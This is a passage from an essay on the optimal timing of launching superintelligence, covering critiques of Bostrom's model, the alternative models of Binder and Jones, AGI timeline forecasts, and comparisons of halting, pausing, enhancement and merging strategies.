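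Even a little concern for future people can make a much longer wait worthwhile. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people would wait eight months and could expect 1,120 years of life. The more generous people would wait 11 years and could expect 1,008 years. The longer wait would reduce the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%.

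Another critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very unlikely routes to immortality. If they had, people today might not exist. This is a good reason not to let one generation's interests decide the question, though it doesn't refute the arithmetic.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete theory. He thinks it might be one element of a plausible moral outlook, and that it helps to examine the elements separately. He also observed that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future ones. His critic agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The critic seems right. The paper's practical advice sounds like a view about what people should do overall, but it comes from an analysis in which extinction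 is no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

People alive today also care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live. Jan Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment appeared earlier, mentions wanting one's children to have happy lives, the world not to end and to live in a world one understands. Bostrom replies to the point about children that a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. That is a fair reply for people who already exist, but those who only hope for grandchildren may also want to wait for their sake, and unborn grandchildren can't wish for an earlier launch in return.

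Kulveit's point about understanding is the same as the concern about comprehension. Bostrom replies that AI could provide better explanations and perhaps enhance people's minds, and that most users already don't understand most of their devices. But every part of a phone has an engineer who understands it and can repair it when it fails. It would be a much bigger change if no living person understood the important machines.

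The model also averages people's interests, although they differ widely. In the worked example, with a starting risk of 50%, the same formula implies that someone with ten years left would want to launch almost immediately, while someone with sixty years left would want to wait about 13 years. Even this understates the difference, because a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that the model assumes for everyone after launch. If she cares only about length of life, she has little reason to hurry until she starts to age.

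Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This assumes that they would get the treatments. Readers of the paper objected that governments or companies might restrict the treatments to the rich. Poor people would then share the danger equally but not the benefits. Readers also objected that a superintelligence obedient to a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death.

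Häggström also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent to the risk. He doesn't require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom answers a related complaint from Kulveit by separating the analysis from the decision, just as a surgeon can explain the odds without choosing for the patient. But one patient's operation doesn't put her neighbours at risk, whereas everyone would share the danger from superintelligence, so those who consented would also be accepting the risk for those who had refused.

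### Two other ways to do the calculation

A model that Binder published in 2021 considers the survival of humanity instead of individual lifespans, so deaths from old age don't count. In Bostrom's summary, waiting exposes humanity to background dangers such as nuclear war, while launching exposes it to the danger from AI. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the background danger.

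If h is the yearly chance that some other danger ends humanity, and the AI risk falls at the rate k as before, people should launch when that risk reaches

h / (h + k).

This is almost Bostrom's formula, with the extinction of the species in place of the death of a person. If h is 0.1% and k is 0.1, the threshold is about 1%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% is about 39 years instead of 9.5. If h is 1%, the threshold rises to 9% and the wait falls to 17 years. Two people who agree completely about AI can therefore disagree by decades about how long to wait if one gives priority to individual lives and the other to the survival of the species.

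In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom describes it, the economist Charles Jones models an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year it runs. At 1% a year, for example, the risk adds up to about 33% over forty years. The planner has to decide how long to keep using the AI, whereas Bostrom and Binder treat the launch as a single gamble.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose AI makes people ten times richer, and then ten times richer again. If each tenfold increase is equally valuable, they may keep running the AI for a long time. If the second is worth only a tenth as much as the first, they should stop much sooner, because they already live comfortably and would be risking that for luxuries. Jones finds that people should tolerate far more risk if the AI also reduces deaths, since extra years of life don't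 lose their value in the same way. His model therefore helps explain Bostrom's results, which come mostly from the promise of a longer life rather than greater wealth.

### How soon AGI might arrive

By the end of 2026, forecasters expected AGI much sooner than they had at the start of the year. In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. It also reported its authors' unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW. Later in November, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported.

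These forecasts concern different things, and Legg's phrase suggests a lower standard than the others. They have also changed quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for that point moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only a slight further shortening. Forecasts that change this much could lengthen again. The AI Futures Project based the November change mainly on an estimate of how far AI already speeds up research at one company, while Epoch AI had found a month earlier that leading models were still poor at inventing a new training method. Anyone choosing a strategy should take 2027 or 2028 seriously without relying on either date.

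The forecasts also matter for Bostrom's model, in which earlier AGI strengthens the case for a long pause, although short pauses are usually best. His paper was circulating by February 2026, when Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) linked to it, and several of his scenarios include ten or twenty years of safety research before AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in 2027, little of that research will have happened. For a risk of 50% today, the best pause after AGI is between 1 and 1.3 years if it follows ten years of research. If AGI is available now, the best pause is 1.3 or 4.1 years, depending on how fast research goes after the first rapid gains. At a risk of 80%, it is more than six years.

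A year or two of pacing could help almost immediately, though given these dates, researchers would probably have to use it by the end of 2028. Genetic enhancement could not produce researchers until the mid-2040s at the earliest, and later if it depends on methods still in the laboratory. Nobody knows how long emulation or implants that improve thinking would take, though emulation would probably take decades without very capable AI.

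### Which comes first

Yudkowsky and Soares would halt AI, enhance people and then build superintelligence. If the enhanced researchers began work in the mid-2040s and needed a few years to succeed, the halt would have to last about 25 years. The table uses Bostrom's basic model to compare this plan with the alternatives by expected years of life for people alive today. It assumes, for illustration, that the enhanced researchers reduce the risk to 10%.

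| What people do | Risk now 95% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 70 years | 700 years |
| Wait as long as it helps, with risk falling 1% a year | 220 years | 700 years |
| Wait as long as it helps, with risk falling 10% a year | 770 years | 900 years |
| Halt for 25 years, then launch at 10% risk | 690 years | 690 years |

If the risk is 95% and ordinary research makes little progress, the halt is by far the best choice, even for people who care only about their own lifespans. Yudkowsky and Soares roughly accept both of those assumptions. At a risk of 50%, the halt is slightly worse than launching now. If ordinary research cuts the risk by 10% a year, a shorter wait is better than the halt in both columns. Bostrom therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about how dangerous AI is and how quickly today's researchers can make it safer.

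The table understates the case for a halt in two ways. Its death rate implies that only 54% of people alive today would survive 25 years, when the true figure would be a good deal higher, and it leaves out future generations, who would benefit from the lower risk. But it also favours the halt by assuming that it lasts 25 years and that the enhanced researchers succeed. A halt that limited only compute would probably fail well before then. If it failed after ten years, people would already have suffered much of the harm from the delay, and the enhanced children would still be at primary school.

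Bostrom would build AGI quickly and pause at the end, when each month of research should be most productive. Amodei wants to start slowing down earlier, with the models that exist now. If AGI is only a year or so away, the two proposals differ little in practice, because a slowdown that began today would soon reach the stage at which Bostrom wants to pause. They differ more if AGI is further off. Bostrom warns that an early pause might then use up people's patience before a pause would help most. A plan to pause later depends on recognising the right moment and being able to stop, which would require companies to keep a finished AGI in the laboratory for more than a year despite strong commercial reasons to release it.

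Neither Bostrom's sequence nor Amodei's leaves enough time for enhanced children to grow up. A third possibility is to pace AI and use it to develop enhancement. AI systems less capable than AGI might help biologists learn to reset the chemical marks in an egg cell, or to deliver gene editors to an adult brain. They could shorten the research considerably, but they couldn't make a child grow up faster. Treatments for adults would avoid that delay, but they would still need clinical trials, and nobody knows whether they would produce a useful gain. People could therefore begin such a programme if AI were paced for a year or two, but they wouldn't have time to benefit from it unless the slowdown later became a long halt.

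AI could help more by reducing deaths during the wait. If it led to treatments that cut the death rate from one in 40 to one in 400, the threshold in the worked example would fall from 19% to about 2%, and the best wait would grow from 9.5 years to about 34, long enough to raise and train a generation of enhanced researchers. One reader criticised Bostrom for considering such treatments without estimating how likely they are. Bostrom agrees that progress in medicine against ageing would be a good reason to wait longer, but expects new treatments to take years to reach most of the world. AI systems capable enough to transform medicine might also help someone make a biological weapon, which would make every extra year of waiting more dangerous.

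The remaining order is to merge with machines while the race continues, as Musk and Altman have suggested. This has the advantage of requiring no agreement with rivals. But implants now restore speech in only a few patients, and they would have to greatly improve healthy people's thinking in about the time Neuralink's speech study allows for checking that its device is safe. If the November forecasts are roughly right, AI will be far ahead of people before implants are good enough to make merging useful. If AGI is decades away, implants could improve a great deal, but AI would improve too.
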